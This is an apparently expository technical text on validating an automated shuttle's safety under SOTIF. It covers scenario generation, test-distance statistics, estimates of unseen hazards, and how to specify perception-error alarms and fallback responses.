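In simulation, a team can try thousands of variants of a scenario without endangering anyone. Engineers start with ranges, for example a shuttle driving at 5 to 25 km/h and a pedestrian crossing at 2 to 6 km/h. A generator picks a value from each range, and the simulator runs the resulting scenario.

Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, reviewed the published methods for doing this. Their search returned 892 articles from before 2023, and 159 remained after they had removed duplicates and irrelevant work. They sorted these into five techniques:

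| Technique | How it produces scenarios | What it finds | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-driven | Rebuilds or varies recorded traffic | Realistic scenarios | Whatever is absent from the recordings |
| Optimisation-based (adversarial) | Searches for the values that make the situation most critical | Hazards specific to the system under test | Hazards far from the one it homes in on |
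| Combinational | Combines scenario elements systematically | Unusual combinations across the whole scenario space | Hazards, except by chance, since it doesn't aim at them |
| Expert-based | Applies traffic rules and human knowledge | Hazards that experts can foresee | Anything beyond their knowledge, and large numbers of variants |
| Random | Draws values or road elements at random | Too few articles to judge | Too few articles to judge |

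The reviewers derived two requirements from the standard. Scenarios must cover the whole ODD and foreseeable misuse, and they must help shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios. The reviewers concluded that existing techniques do not meet these requirements. Data-driven and adversarial methods concentrate on moving road users, while temporary changes to the road, such as construction sites, get the least attention overall. The reviewers recommend combining techniques, so that one makes the scenarios realistic, another widens their range and a third introduces the hazards.

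Birkemeyer and colleagues used a very strict test of coverage. They looked for any relevant element that a method left out, and found some for every automated approach, such as gravel, yellow lane markings, a broken bulb in a traffic light, motorbikes or snow. Almost any method would fail this test if it had to cover the whole world, but they accept that a method can cover a limited ODD. The shuttle never drives in snow, but it may well meet a motorbike or a broken traffic light. Its developers can therefore apply the same test to their own generator by walking the loop and noting what the simulator lacks.

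The review also judged scenarios by their design, without running them on a vehicle. It counted a scenario as hazardous if it contained a potential trigger such as a near miss, so its results don't show how many real hazards each technique would have found. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes a method that joins combinatorial testing with parameter sampling, but notes that it still depends on expert knowledge.

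Newer work uses AI agents to invent scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) encodes each generated layout in a text file and runs it in a 3D simulator. If the navigation software breaks a safety limit, the framework flags an unknown hazardous scenario (Area 3). Strictly, the scenario is then known and no longer in Area 3, because anyone can rerun the file. The layouts use a coarse grid of symbols instead of realistic images, which suits blocked views, clutter and narrow passages but would probably not reveal that a detector fails on a reflection.

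### Road driving

On the road, the team tests the real camera in real light among things that nobody catalogued, which may include a person carrying a mirror across the street. Long drives also show how often each kind of scene occurs, which a simulator alone cannot show. They tend to miss rare events, because the shuttle has to be there when one happens.

A team can improve its chances of finding unknown hazardous scenarios by testing on difficult streets. Betschinske and colleagues report that ISO allows developers to select test routes by how critical they are. This is fine for discovery, since a scenario found outside a busy school is still real. To estimate how often events happen, however, the team has to correct for its choice of routes. If streets near schools make up five times as large a share of the test as of normal service, each event there should count as a fifth of an event.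 Betschinske and colleagues found no published road test that made such a correction.

### Mining recorded drives

Test vehicles record far more video than anyone can watch, so teams need software to select what people should review. One approach searches for errors that the developers' current explanations don't cover, and another searches for scenes that look unusual.

Adee and colleagues took the first approach with a lidar system that detects vehicles. Two experts listed the conditions they expected to cause misses, including occlusion (another object hides part of a vehicle), truncation (part of the vehicle lies outside the sensor's view) and reflections. The researchers linked these conditions in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each effect. They learned the probabilities from 80% of their data and searched the remaining 20% for outcomes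 to which the network assigned a low probability. The network already explains why the lidar would miss a car largely hidden behind a truck, but a miss in plain view may have a cause that nobody has put in the network.

The data came from a car with four lidars, driven mostly on European highways. The paper reports around 20,000 instances, but its breakdown by road type adds up to about 200,500 points, only 863 of them urban. A scene went to the experts if more than 5% of its objects had outcomes among the rarest 5%. On average, this rule selected 3.68% of the test scenes. For missed vehicles, the experts examined 62 scenes and identified possible new triggering conditions in 33 of them. They found no explanation for the other 29 and accepted them as random.

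Traffic density and vehicle dimensions each came up 20 times, and cars loaded on a trailer came up five times. Eight findings were labeling errors, which are useful to know about but unrelated to the lidar. The researchers then changed the network and recounted the improbable scenes. If the number fell, the new condition explained some of them.

| Change to the network | Change in flagged scenes for missed vehicles | Experts' conclusion |
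|---|---|---|
| Add traffic density | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Add type of road | −4.2% | More data needed |
| Add vehicle activity, such as parked or moving | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Remove truncation | +0.5% | More data needed |

This is a discovery method because it identifies a candidate cause and tests it, though traffic density is an unsurprising finding. The trailer would have been more interesting, but the researchers had no labels to test it. The method also requires someone to label the vehicles' true positions first, to show which ones the lidar missed. Adee and colleagues warn that a third factor could explain the effect of traffic density, and that repeating the procedure would not prove the list of conditions complete.

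The second approach uses a novelty detector offline. The software can be the same as in the shuttle's alarm, but offline it can take all night over a day's driving, look at frames from after the event, and use a model too large for the vehicle. False alarms also do less harm. If a reviewer spends one minute on each clip, a thousand false alarms take about 17 hours to review, whereas in service they could cause a thousand unneeded stops with passengers standing in the aisle. The team can therefore set a much lower threshold offline and catch more.

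In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) argue that lists of example cases do not scale, and propose recognising difficult images from the distribution of the training data. They report strong results on standard benchmarks, which they extended for the purpose.

A benchmark can be misleading, however. Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026), in *Asleep at the Wheel*, hid half of each image from a model and had it predict a numerical summary of the whole. The worse the prediction, the higher the clip's novelty score. They first tested the score on 64 clips, half of them worth reviewing. Average precision, which measures how near the top of the ranking the worthwhile clips come, was 0.89, against 0.50 for a random order. But 22 of the 32 worthwhile clips came from different datasets than the routine clips, and the score mostly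 reflected which dataset a clip came from.

The researchers then tested the novelty score on 83 clips from a single dataset, 20 of them worth reviewing. Its average precision fell to 0.29, compared with 0.24 for chance, and three of its ten highest-ranked clips were worth reviewing. A simple classifier trained on human-labelled clips, using the same numerical summaries, reached 0.50 and got six of its top ten right. The summaries therefore contained information about which clips were worth reviewing, but the novelty score extracted it poorly.

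The test was small and covered only one model and one way of hiding parts of the image. Pavuluri and colleagues also averaged over each clip, which may have obscured small objects. Even so, the shuttle's team could easily make the same mistake. If it installs a new camera in spring, the detector may rank every spring recording as novel. The team should check the detector on worthwhile and routine clips from the same camera and streets. People should also review a random sample of the clips that the detector ranked low, since a hazard that looks ordinary will be among those.

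### When the search may stop

Developers need a reason to stop searching. A long drive without harm is a better reason than covering every class of the ODD, which is not enough because the coverage figure excludes factors missing from the catalogue.

Suppose harmful events occur independently of each other at a constant rate r per kilometre. The probability of driving N kilometres without any is then e^(−rN). To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean drive, set this probability to 5%:

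e^(−rN) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

If a drive of N kilometres has no harmful event, the rate of such events is therefore at most about 3/N per kilometre, with 95% confidence. A drive of 1.5 million kilometres without a harmful event bounds the rate at about 2 per million kilometres, and a bound of 1 per million takes 3 million kilometres. The 95% describes the test. If the true rate were 2 per million kilometres, only about one in twenty drives of 1.5 million kilometres would have no harmful event.

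Annex C.3 of the standard contains the same formula, solved for the distance, as Betschinske and colleagues report. They add that ISO prescribes no confidence level and uses 67% in its example. The choice makes a large difference to a bound of 1 per million:

| Confidence | Clean distance needed | Chance that a system exactly at the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 1.1 million km | 1 in 3 |
| 95% | 3.0 million km | 1 in 20 |
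| 99% | 4.6 million km | 1 in 100 |

If a harmful event happens after 2.9 million kilometres, the test has failed. The team can't turn the failure into a pass by driving further, because extra kilometres give an unsafe system more chances to pass by luck. The team may have to modify the shuttle and restart from zero. A team could plan from the outset to allow one event, but it would then need about 4.7 million kilometres for the same bound at 95% confidence.

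The route also has to resemble normal service. Three million kilometres driven on quiet Sunday mornings would provide little evidence of how the shuttle handles a weekday afternoon outside a school. At a constant 25 km/h, one shuttle would need 120,000 hours to cover that distance, and ten shuttles driving ten hours a day would need more than three years.

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, call this problem the "Approval Trap". They describe how BMW validated its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver watching the road. Their alternative to testing the whole car is to test its components separately and calculate the car's failure rate from the results. In their example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the first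 sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. They estimate from this that two sensors will miss the same pedestrian about 1.1 times in 100,000. To reach a similar estimate by testing the whole car, they would need about 100,000 stops without a failure.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. A mirror could make them fail together by hiding a person from both the camera and the lidar. Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways of shortening road tests, including redundancy, and concluded that none can fully replace driving.

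### Estimating how much is still unseen

A test drive without harm bounds the overall rate of harm from known and unknown scenarios, but it doesn't show how many kinds of problems the team has not yet encountered. To estimate that, the team can apply the Good-Turing method, which Good published in 1953, to its log of lesser events, such as hard braking or late detections.

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) introduces the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. After many draws, the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next ball has a new colour is the number of colours seen exactly once, divided by the number of draws.

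Suppose the team has logged 2,000 events and sorted them into types, and 30 of the types have occurred only once. The estimate is 30/2,000, so about 1.5% of future events will be of new types. To see why, take one event out of the log and ask whether its type appears among the other 1,999. For 30 of the 2,000 events it does not, and each of these would have been a surprise if it had come last. (The estimate has a slight bias, because it strictly describes a log with one event fewer.)

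The team can convert this 1.5% share of events into a distance. If it logged the 2,000 events over 500,000 kilometres, it saw four per thousand kilometres. At that rate, it should expect an event of a new type roughly every 17,000 kilometres.

This is only an estimate, and a team under pressure to release may be tempted to recalculate it every week and stop at the first low value, which may be low by chance. The simplest remedy is to freeze the list of types and decide in advance how many further events to check. If none of the next 200 events is of a new type, the 3/N rule gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the share of events that are of new types, with 95% confidence.

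*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a more flexible method, based on an imaginary gambler who bets that failures of new types are rarer than a given share. The gambler's winnings grow as testing continues without new types, and once they are large enough, the method rules that share out. The resulting upper bound stays valid however often the developer checks it and whenever testing stops. On recorded sessions of AI coding agents, it was tighter than a Good-Turing bound that allowed only a single look. Nobody has yet shown that it works as well on driving data, though the mathematics doesn't depend on the subject.

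All these estimates assume that the next event comes from the same mix as the logged ones. If the shuttle moves to a new loop, or the city opens a street market on the old one, 1.5% may be far too low. Li and colleagues have extended their method to tests whose mix of tasks differs from later use, but the developer has to know how the two mixes differ.

The team must also classify events consistently, and the estimate depends on how fine its categories are. The estimate is zero if the team files every event under "perception error", because no type then occurs only once, and 100% if it treats every event as its own type. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) demonstrates the effect with data from wearable motion sensors. When the definition of a state was refined from activity alone to activity, tilt and intensity, the number of observed states rose from 14 to 78, and the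 share of the data in poorly covered states also rose. With an even finer division, about 95% of the data fell in states observed fewer than five times. An assessor should therefore ask for the classification rules and ask whether the team wrote them down before it counted.

Finally, an event has to be detected before it can be counted. According to *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023), which describes work at Waymo, how easily an event can be measured depends partly on whether software can identify it in the driving data. If the shuttle logs only hard braking and narrowly passes a pedestrian its detector overlooked, the log will have no entry for the event. Such events could be common, and the Good-Turing estimate would not reflect them.

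### What the team gains from a discovery

If engineers encounter the person with the mirror during a test drive before release, they can follow the steps ASAM sets out for such incidents. They gather the report, the vehicle's data and the camera footage, and reconstruct the movements of the shuttle and everyone nearby. They then write a condition the simulator can use to detect the hazard, such as a gap of less than 1 metre at more than 10 km/h. Finally, they vary the parameters to see which ones matter, and pass on the triggering condition with an estimate of how often it occurs.

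At the end of the search, the team has a description that lets other engineers reproduce the scenario, so the scenario has reached the "described" stage of the four-stage test. The team probably also knows the cause. An alarm provides neither, and if it fires at 25 km/h with the pedestrian 14 metres ahead, the shuttle has about two seconds to respond. If the team finds the scenario before release, developers have weeks or months, which is enough time to add a sensor or retrain the detector. Every shuttle benefits from that change, whether or not its alarm would have fired. Engineers can also get the description and cause from fleet data after release, but the shuttles are already carrying passengers by then.

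### If rare scenarios are too many to find

Critics can object that there are too many rare scenarios for a search to find them all. The strength of this objection depends on how the risk is distributed across scenarios.

Suppose a shuttle has one harmful event per million kilometres. If ten equally common types of scenario cause 90% of the events, a team that finds and fixes one type removes 9% of the risk, so the search is worth the effort. If instead a thousand types each cause one event per billion kilometres, the team would find about three of them in a test of 3 million kilometres. Fixing all three would remove only 0.3% of the risk, so the critics are right that the search is not worth the effort in this case.

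The team can get some idea of which case it faces from its log. The Good-Turing estimate falls as testing goes on if a few types account for most events, but stays near 100% if almost every event is of a new type. Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the unseen share eventually approaches zero, but nobody can say in advance how long that will take. With enough rare types, the share can stay near 100% for as long as any team could practically test.

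The standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, not an exhaustive search. The zero-event bound applies whether that risk comes from a thousand rare scenario types or ten common ones. If the bound is too high and the risk is spread across many rare types, more searching will hardly lower it. The team then needs measures that work without a description of each scenario, such as a lower speed or braking for anything solid. A novelty alarm may be one such measure if enough of the rare types look unfamiliar to the camera and the shuttle can respond in time.

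## Specifying what the alarm must detect

An alarm lowers the risk from undiscovered scenarios only if it fires when the shuttle is about to do something dangerous. A novelty alarm fires when an image is unusual, even if there is no danger, as the mural showed. Suppose the city's bus company repaints its white buses in black and orange stripes. The training images contain no striped buses, so the alarm fires at every one, although the detector draws a correct box round each bus and the shuttle keeps its distance. Further along the street, a woman in a grey coat steps out between two parked grey cars. The training images contain thousands of such scenes, so the novelty score stays low, but the detector classifies her as part of a car. The alarm has correctly sorted both images into novel and familiar without reducing the risk in either case.

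Hodge and colleagues noticed that some researchers nevertheless judge how safely a system will operate by how well it separates familiar from unfamiliar data. If a developer writes the alarm's requirement in those terms, the alarm will fire for unfamiliar data such as the bus.

### Novelty detection and error detection

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, gave the two tasks separate names. Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that do not come from the same distribution as the training data. Out-of-model-scope detection looks for inputs that a particular model gets wrong. If f(x) is the model's output for an input x, and Ω(x) is the correct answer, the model's scope is

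D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect error monitor fires for every input outside D_f and for no other. Retraining the detector changes f, and therefore the set of images on which the alarm should fire. The training distribution is also harder to define than the scope. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. The errors at each step can be counted using the correct labels, but there is no way to tell at which step the photographs left the training distribution.

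To test how well novelty detection can substitute for error detection, the researchers used three collections of small images, two of everyday objects and animals and one of house numbers. They paired each collection with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets contained classes absent from training, three contained blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network. They tested each pairing on two network architectures, for a total of 54 test cases. They then simulated a perfect novelty detector by flagging exactly the images from the unfamiliar sets.

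Even this perfect detector missed some of the network's errors. Across the 18 cases with new classes, the median share it caught was below 93%, because the network also misclassified some familiar images. The detector did worse on altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

Tests like these can still overstate how well novelty detection catches errors, because they contain so many novel images. Suppose a network misclassifies 8% of familiar images and all novel ones, and a detector flags every novel image and no familiar ones. Among 10,000 familiar and 10,000 novel images, the detector catches 10,000 of 10,800 errors, or 93%. Among 10,000 familiar and 100 novel images, which is closer to what a shuttle meets on the same loop every day, it catches 100 of 900 errors, or 11%, although its novelty score is still perfect.

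Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking changed with the task. One of them, Outside-the-Box, records the range of the network's internal values on the training data and rejects anything outside it. It was clearly the most cautious of the six when the task was catching errors, but not when it was catching novelty, so a developer who chose by novelty results could have passed it over. They improved a simple version of it by leaving out the training images that the network misclassified, which raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77% with almost no change in the share of its alarms that were justified.

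### Measuring what the alarm gains and costs

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for a monitor. Let S be a score for how safe the outcome is after an image xᵢ, and M a score for how well the vehicle gets on with its trip. Over n images:

Safety gain = (1/n) Σ [S(detector with alarm, xᵢ) − S(detector alone, xᵢ)]

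Residual hazard = (1/n) Σ [S(perfect detector, xᵢ) − S(detector with alarm, xᵢ)]

Availability cost = (1/n) Σ [M(detector alone, xᵢ) − M(detector with alarm, xᵢ)]

In the simplest version, S is 0 if the detector is wrong and the alarm stays silent, and 1 otherwise. M is 0 if the detector is right and the alarm fires, and 1 otherwise. The safety gain is the share of all images where the alarm catches an error, the residual hazard is the share where it misses one, and the availability cost is the share where it fires falsely.

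Suppose the shuttle's team runs the detector and the alarm on 10,000 images. The detector misses a person in 100 of them, and the alarm fires on 70 of those and on 990 of the other images. The engineers review the 100 misses and find that in 90, the person was on the far pavement or the detector picked them up again in the next image. The other 10 belong to sequences in which the shuttle would have failed to brake in time, and the alarm fired on 4 of these.

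| | Counting every missed person | Counting only hazardous misses |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, and a miss to catch | 70 | 4 |
| Silence, and a miss to catch | 30 | 6 |
| Alarm, nothing to catch | 990 | 1,056 |
| Silence, nothing to catch | 8,910 | 8,934 |
| Safety gain | 0.70% | 0.04% |
| Residual hazard | 0.30% | 0.06% |
| Availability cost | 9.90% | 10.56% |

In this invented example, the same alarm catches 70% of the misses by one count and 40% by the other. Guerin and colleagues found a similar drop in a driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in 53 runs, most of which had an image fault such as smoke, sun flare or noise. Their monitor caught about three quarters of the problems when scored by detection errors, with a 6.5% loss of availability. When scored by collisions, it prevented half of the accidents and cut the time the car spent moving by 80%. Each stop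 ended the run, so one false alarm could eliminate all the remaining driving time. The simulation also assumed that the car stopped instantly, which a real car can't do.

The simplest version counts a false alarm only as lost availability. In the same paper's drone emergency-landing example, some false alarms lowered safety, because rejecting a good landing place could force the drone down somewhere worse. A shuttle that brakes hard for a striped bus also does harm, and its developers should subtract that harm from the safety gain.

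*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* applied the three measures to road photographs in 2025. Its "fuzzy" monitor learns readable rules that link weather, street type, time of day and image quality to the detector's misses. In the test of hazardous misses, the hazard was a stopped car ahead that the detector missed.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
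|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43.1% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 39.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39.1% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 76.9% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.00% | 0.50% | 3.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than the alternatives while maintaining availability. These figures contradict the safety claim for hazardous misses. The monitor caught none of them, and its availability cost was low because it rarely fired. The paper attributes the zero to the small number of hazards left in the conditions it tested, but the neural network caught most of them while firing on three quarters of the images. The sample of hazardous misses is also small, since 0.5% of the roughly 2,300 test images is about 11 images. Safety gain plus residual hazard should equal the detector's own rate of hazardous misses and so be the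 same for every monitor, but here the sum ranges from 0.38% to 0.57%. The table is therefore a poor basis for ranking the monitors, but it does show why an assessor should ask for all three measures, since a monitor that never fires has a perfect availability cost.

### Input, internal activations or output

A monitor can score the camera image, the values inside the detector's neural network (its activations), or the detector's results.

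Monitoring the image works with any detector and can reveal fog or a dirty lens. But the score contains no information about what the detector did with the image, which is why the striped bus sets off the alarm. In their master's thesis *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, supervised at Volvo Cars, Chen and Wang (2025) compared monitoring images with monitoring activations in simulated streets and chose activations. The detector tended to perform worse the further the activations were from their usual values.

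Developers can also use activations to train a monitor directly on the detector's mistakes. This is strictly an error monitor rather than a novelty alarm, but it can fill the same role in the vehicle. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict whether a detector had missed a person by comparing the detector's activations with those of a general-purpose vision network. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor let through, compared with 64.3% in all images. Three novelty scores, used in the same way, reached only about 65%.

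The error monitor's advantage nearly vanished on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as paintings, sketches and scenes in bad weather. The detector found 34.2% of the people in the images that the error monitor accepted, compared with 32.8% in those accepted using the best novelty score. This is a concern for developers who want protection against unknown scenarios, because those scenarios may well look different from the error monitor's training data. The measure also leaves out how many images a monitor rejects, and a monitor could improve its result by rejecting images of crowds.

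An output monitor checks whether the detector's results make sense over time. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes one that tracks objects. When sun glare made a detector miss a pedestrian for 12 images in a row, the monitor fired because a nearby person had vanished without leaving the area. It caught 29 of 31 such failures. This kind of alarm doesn't fire for the striped bus and doesn't require a definition of novelty. However, a check for vanished objects can't fire for a person the detector has never found, such as someone who steps out from behind a van already carrying a mirror.

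### Threshold and persistence

In current research, lowering the alarm threshold to catch more errors produces a great many false alarms. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored the activations of a lidar detector on recorded city drives. Their monitor had to recognise frames in which the detector had missed at least one road user in a corridor ahead of the car. About 15% of the 6,019 test frames contained such a miss.

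| Share of frames with a miss that the monitor flagged | Share of other frames it also flagged |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the 80% setting, about 22% of the alarms would be justified, compared with 15% for randomly chosen frames. A pure novelty score, based on the distance to the most similar error-free training frames, scored a frame with a miss higher than one without in 62% of pairs, compared with 70% for the trained monitor and 50% for chance.

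The false-alarm rate that developers measure before release may not hold in service. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, reports that a threshold chosen to give 5% false alarms in validation gave 26.5% in later tests, while a different kind of monitor stayed at 2.3%. The requirement should therefore apply to the rate in service, which the team has to keep measuring.

Developers can suppress brief false alarms by requiring several warnings in a row. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) measured how this affects collision warnings in simulated motorway traffic. They compared an older monitor, which flags camera images that an autoencoder reconstructs poorly, with their own, which combines signals from perception, prediction, planning and control to predict a collision within three seconds. They set both monitors' thresholds to give false alarms on 5% of frames. When a single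 warning was enough, the image monitor warned of 97.3% of the collisions and the combined monitor warned of 81.3%. When ten in a row were required, the figures fell to 12.0% and 34.7%.

The 97.3% catch rate may be largely luck, because it is based on single warnings. The test set had 25 collisions, with about 59 frames each in the final three seconds. An alarm that fired at random on 5% of frames would have given at least one warning before 95% of the collisions (1 − 0.95⁵⁹), but would almost never have given ten in a row. Cheng and colleagues counted a safe run as falsely flagged after any one warning, so their results don't show how many false alarms requiring several warnings in a row would avoid.

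At ten images a second, requiring three alarms in a row adds a delay of 0.2 seconds, in which the shuttle travels 1.4 metres at 25 km/h. This would filter out a flicker of light but not the bus, which stays in view much longer. Developers can also give the monitor several frames at once and let it learn from the changes between them. In TRIM, using four frames instead of one cut false alarms from 54% to 50% at the 80% setting. The gain is small, but the vehicle doesn't have to wait for repeated alarms.

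### Whole scene or single object

A whole-scene alarm gives one signal for the entire image. It can fire for a person the detector has missed, but it doesn't show the shuttle or the remote operator where the problem is. The monitor in TRIM has this limitation, as Yatbaz and colleagues acknowledge. An alarm attached to a single object is easier to act on, and the shuttle can ignore it if the object is on the far side of a fence. But a missed person has no bounding box to attach an alarm to, unless the software tracked them earlier or another sensor detected them.

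A compromise is to raise one alarm that covers only the part of the scene that matters. Yatbaz and colleagues counted only misses within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. A similar corridor would prevent most of the shuttle's alarms about murals, but the team would have to make it wide enough to include people about to step off the pavement.

The team can also rank misses by the braking they would require. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) calculates how hard the vehicle would have to brake, after its reaction time, for each moment a detector misses an object, and takes the highest value. The shuttle can easily make up for a miss that requires 0.5 m/s², but the alarm has to catch one that requires 6 m/s². When the detector reports an object that doesn't exist, the paper multiplies the average braking by its duration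 to get the speed the vehicle would lose unnecessarily.

### The latest useful moment

Most benchmarks count an alarm as a success even if it fires after the last chance to brake. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) showed how much this matters with a simulated robot arm that had learned to move a box. They introduced changes absent from training, such as a heavier box or one that slid across the table. Given one moment from the changed task and one from the unchanged task, three novelty detectors ranked the pair correctly about 90% of the time.

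The researchers then replayed every episode in which the arm had dropped the box dangerously. Working backwards from the drop, they froze the arm one step earlier each time until the drop no longer happened, and counted only alarms raised before that point. The detectors caught 52%, 55% and 65% on average, with false-alarm rates above 80%. When the box was sliding, freezing the arm could have prevented only 27 of 68 drops, however early the alarm.

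The shuttle's team can do the same in simulation by braking earlier and earlier before each collision. It should also compare the alarm with one that fires at random. In one group of tests in *RESCUE*, a random alarm came too late in about 73% of recoverable failures because the chance to recover often passed early, so a late alarm in those tests doesn't by itself prove that a monitor has poor timing.

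The deadline also depends on the rest of the vehicle. In the fuzzy-monitor study, the tracking software loses a stopped car after nine missed images in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. The study uses ten images a second, so the alarm and the response together have 1.4 seconds from the first miss.

### From a wish to a requirement

"The alarm shall detect unknown objects" is a weak requirement. Assessors cannot test it, because nobody has a list of unknown objects, and an alarm that fires on every image satisfies it. It also does not distinguish dangerous unknown objects from harmless ones. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) gives the example of a detector that mistakes a heavy metal object in the middle of the lane for rubbish. An unfamiliar paper bag in the same place would be equally unknown but harmless.

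The shuttle's requirement must specify the behaviour, the deadline and the conditions, as well as the detection and false-alarm rates that Hodge and colleagues ask for. The numbers here are illustrative, and a real team would derive them from its acceptance criteria.

| Element | Weak requirement | Usable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| What to catch | Unknown objects | The shuttle fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path because the detector has missed them |
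| Latest useful moment | Not stated | The alarm fires while the shuttle is still at least 16 metres from the pedestrian |
| Catch rate | Not stated | At least 80% of encounters in which the pedestrian was in view before that point |
| False alarms | Not stated | At most one per 100 km in normal service |
| Conditions | Not stated | Daylight, no snow, the approved loop, up to 25 km/h, with named versions of camera, detector and alarm |

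The usable version of the requirement names the dangerous behaviour and leaves its cause open. It therefore covers a mirror, a grey coat and causes nobody has thought of, and engineers can still test it. But they can only stage causes they know, so the risk calculation has to account for how well the catch rate carries over to undiscovered ones. The requirement excludes pedestrians who first come into view at less than 16 metres. The alarm can't be relied on to protect them, so the developers must count them in the residual risk.

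Testing the two rates requires different evidence. Fourteen independent staged encounters without a miss would support the 80% detection rate with 95% confidence, since an alarm that caught only 80% would pass such a test about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). The false-alarm limit requires 300 km of normal driving without a false alarm, by the 3/N rule. The number of test runs cannot replace this distance requirement. *Taming Silent Failures* reports no false alarms in 100 normal runs and concludes that the true rate is at most 3.6% per run. For a shuttle driving 30 loops a day, with each loop counted as a run, that limit would allow about one false alarm daily.

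One false alarm per 100 km is a strict limit. The shuttle takes four hours to cover that distance and records 144,000 images. A false-alarm rate of 5% per image, a common setting in research, would flag 7,200 of them. Even if many of these merged into single alarms, the total would far exceed the limit. TRIM's monitor flagged half of the harmless frames at an 80% catch rate, and Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using it to support other evidence rather than as an alarm on its own. A team can accept a lower catch rate, combine the alarm with a second sensor, or choose a milder response. Passengers will tolerate many more false alarms if the shuttle slows to 15 km/h than if it brakes hard, so the team can't set the tolerated rate until it has decided how the shuttle will respond to an alarm.

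## Specifying the response to an alarm

An alarm changes the risk of a drive only through the response to it. If the shuttle's alarm fires while a person carries a mirror across the street, but the shuttle continues at 25 km/h, the person is in as much danger as without the alarm. Developers therefore have to specify the response as carefully as the alarm.

In ISO's definition, a fallback follows a failure, a detected functional insufficiency or potentially hazardous behaviour. A high novelty score does not prove any of these, so the developers have to specify that an alarm starts a fallback and which fallback it starts.

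### What the vehicle can do

The vehicle can slow down or leave more room, switch to a simpler perception path, stop, hand over to a driver, or call a remote operator. Most of these correspond to a heading in clause 8 of the standard. Slowing down is a functional restriction that lasts as long as the alarm. Passing control to a driver, or a decision to a remote operator, counts as handing over authority. The simpler perception path is a system modification that the developers make in advance. Stopping has no heading of its own, but it is the usual minimal risk condition at the end of a fallback.

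Slowing down is the mildest response and gives the other safeguards more time. With gentle braking of 2 m/s², the shuttle needs 4.3 metres to stop from 15 km/h and 12 metres from 25 km/h. But slowing down doesn't prevent a collision by itself. Suppose the alarm fires 16 metres from the person with the mirror, the latest point the requirement allows, and the brakes respond 0.2 seconds later. When the shuttle has slowed to 15 km/h, it is about 7 metres from the person, and another sensor or a better camera angle has to reveal them within 0.6 seconds. If neither does, the shuttle hits them at 15 km/h.

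The developers also have to decide when the restriction ends. If the shuttle speeds up as soon as the score drops, it may do so just as the mirror turns and the image looks like an ordinary street again.

To leave more room, the shuttle needs the object's location, which a whole-scene alarm does not give. To move out towards the oncoming lane, it also has to check that the lane is free, possibly with the same detector that the alarm has just indicated may be unreliable.

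A simpler perception path helps if it can detect what the first path missed. The lidar safety layer that Bansal and colleagues built is an example, although both the camera and the lidar might miss a large mirror. The simpler path must also be good enough for the shuttle to drive using it alone. Lidar geometry can't show whether a traffic light is red, so a shuttle that stops using its neural networks in the middle of a junction may be worse off. If the simpler path is reliable and runs all the time, the shuttle can brake for whatever it finds without waiting for an alarm.

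Stopping requires the least understanding of the scene, but no response is safe everywhere, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out. That paper, a survey of robots and other machines that act physically, notes that a robot that is balancing or carrying a load can cause harm by stopping suddenly. A stop by the shuttle carries the hazards of unneeded braking and may leave it on tram tracks or in front of a fire station. Pulling over avoids some of these problems but requires driving further while the perception is in doubt.

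Handing over to a driver requires what ISO calls a fallback-ready user, someone who can operate the vehicle and intervene within a time appropriate to what they are doing instead of driving. A person reading a report needs longer than one watching the road. If the handover comes too late, the driver has to control a moving vehicle before they understand the situation. The shuttle has no fallback-ready user on board.

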